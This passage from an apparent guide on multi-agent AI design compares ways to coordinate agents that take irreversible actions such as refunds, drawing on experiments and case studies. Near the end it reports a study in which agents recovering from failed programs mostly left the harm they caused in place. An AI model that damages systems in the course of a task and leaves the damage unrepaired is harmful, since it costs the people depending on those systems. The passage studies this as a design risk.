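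The stronger case against a single agent is that it may be slow, or that the work can safely be shared.

| Arrangement | Most suitable for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does the whole task | Short tasks with irreversible actions | A silent agent holds up the task. |
| Many agents draft and one commits | Difficult decisions followed by a quick action | Drafting costs more, and the final choice may be wrong. |
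| Each agent gets part of the mandate | Many independent actions | Hidden connections can cause conflicts. |
| Agents act at once and undo mistakes | Reversible work with few conflicts | Some effects cannot be undone. |

In a *many drafters with one committer* design, several agents could investigate a disputed refund, but only one could request the payment. This keeps most of the speed of parallel work, because reasoning takes far longer than sending a request. The gateway can detect drafts based on old information. In *Insuring Every Action*, permission to act includes a fingerprint of the data behind the decision and becomes unusable if that data has changed.

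Extra drafts don't guarantee a better decision. In one experiment cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, teams of agents used about 15 times as many tokens as a single agent. In another, majority voting sometimes discarded a correct answer that one agent had found. The committer can also become a bottleneck, as it did at Cursor.

*Divided mandates* are better for a firm with 1,000 refunds to issue. Each order gets its own record, token and key, so agents can work in parallel, and an agent that stops responding delays only its own order. If the refunds share a budget, each agent's share has to come out of the total.

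This works only if the parts are independent. The book describes six planned code changes that looked ready to run together until a check found that four involved the same file. Three of the six could run at once, and the others had to wait. Tasks can also conflict through a shared database, a test environment or an outside service.

*Optimistic work with undo* suits code and internal documents, where agents can work on private copies and software can reject conflicting changes. *Agent Mesh* (2026) describes a platform that does this. Work inside the copies caused no duplicates after a crash or retry, but some actions, including database writes, software installations and paid calls to language models, took effect outside them. An event log outside the copies also kept collecting entries from earlier runs.

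Undo is a poor safeguard for payments, partly because agents rarely repair their own mistakes. In Trofimov and Novikov's study of agents recovering from failed programs, 49 of the 51 recoveries that did harm left the damage in place at the end of the run. An undo can even cause a new error if nobody has confirmed whether the original action went through. For example, a firm that refunds an order because it doesn't know whether the customer's payment went through will lose money if it didn't.
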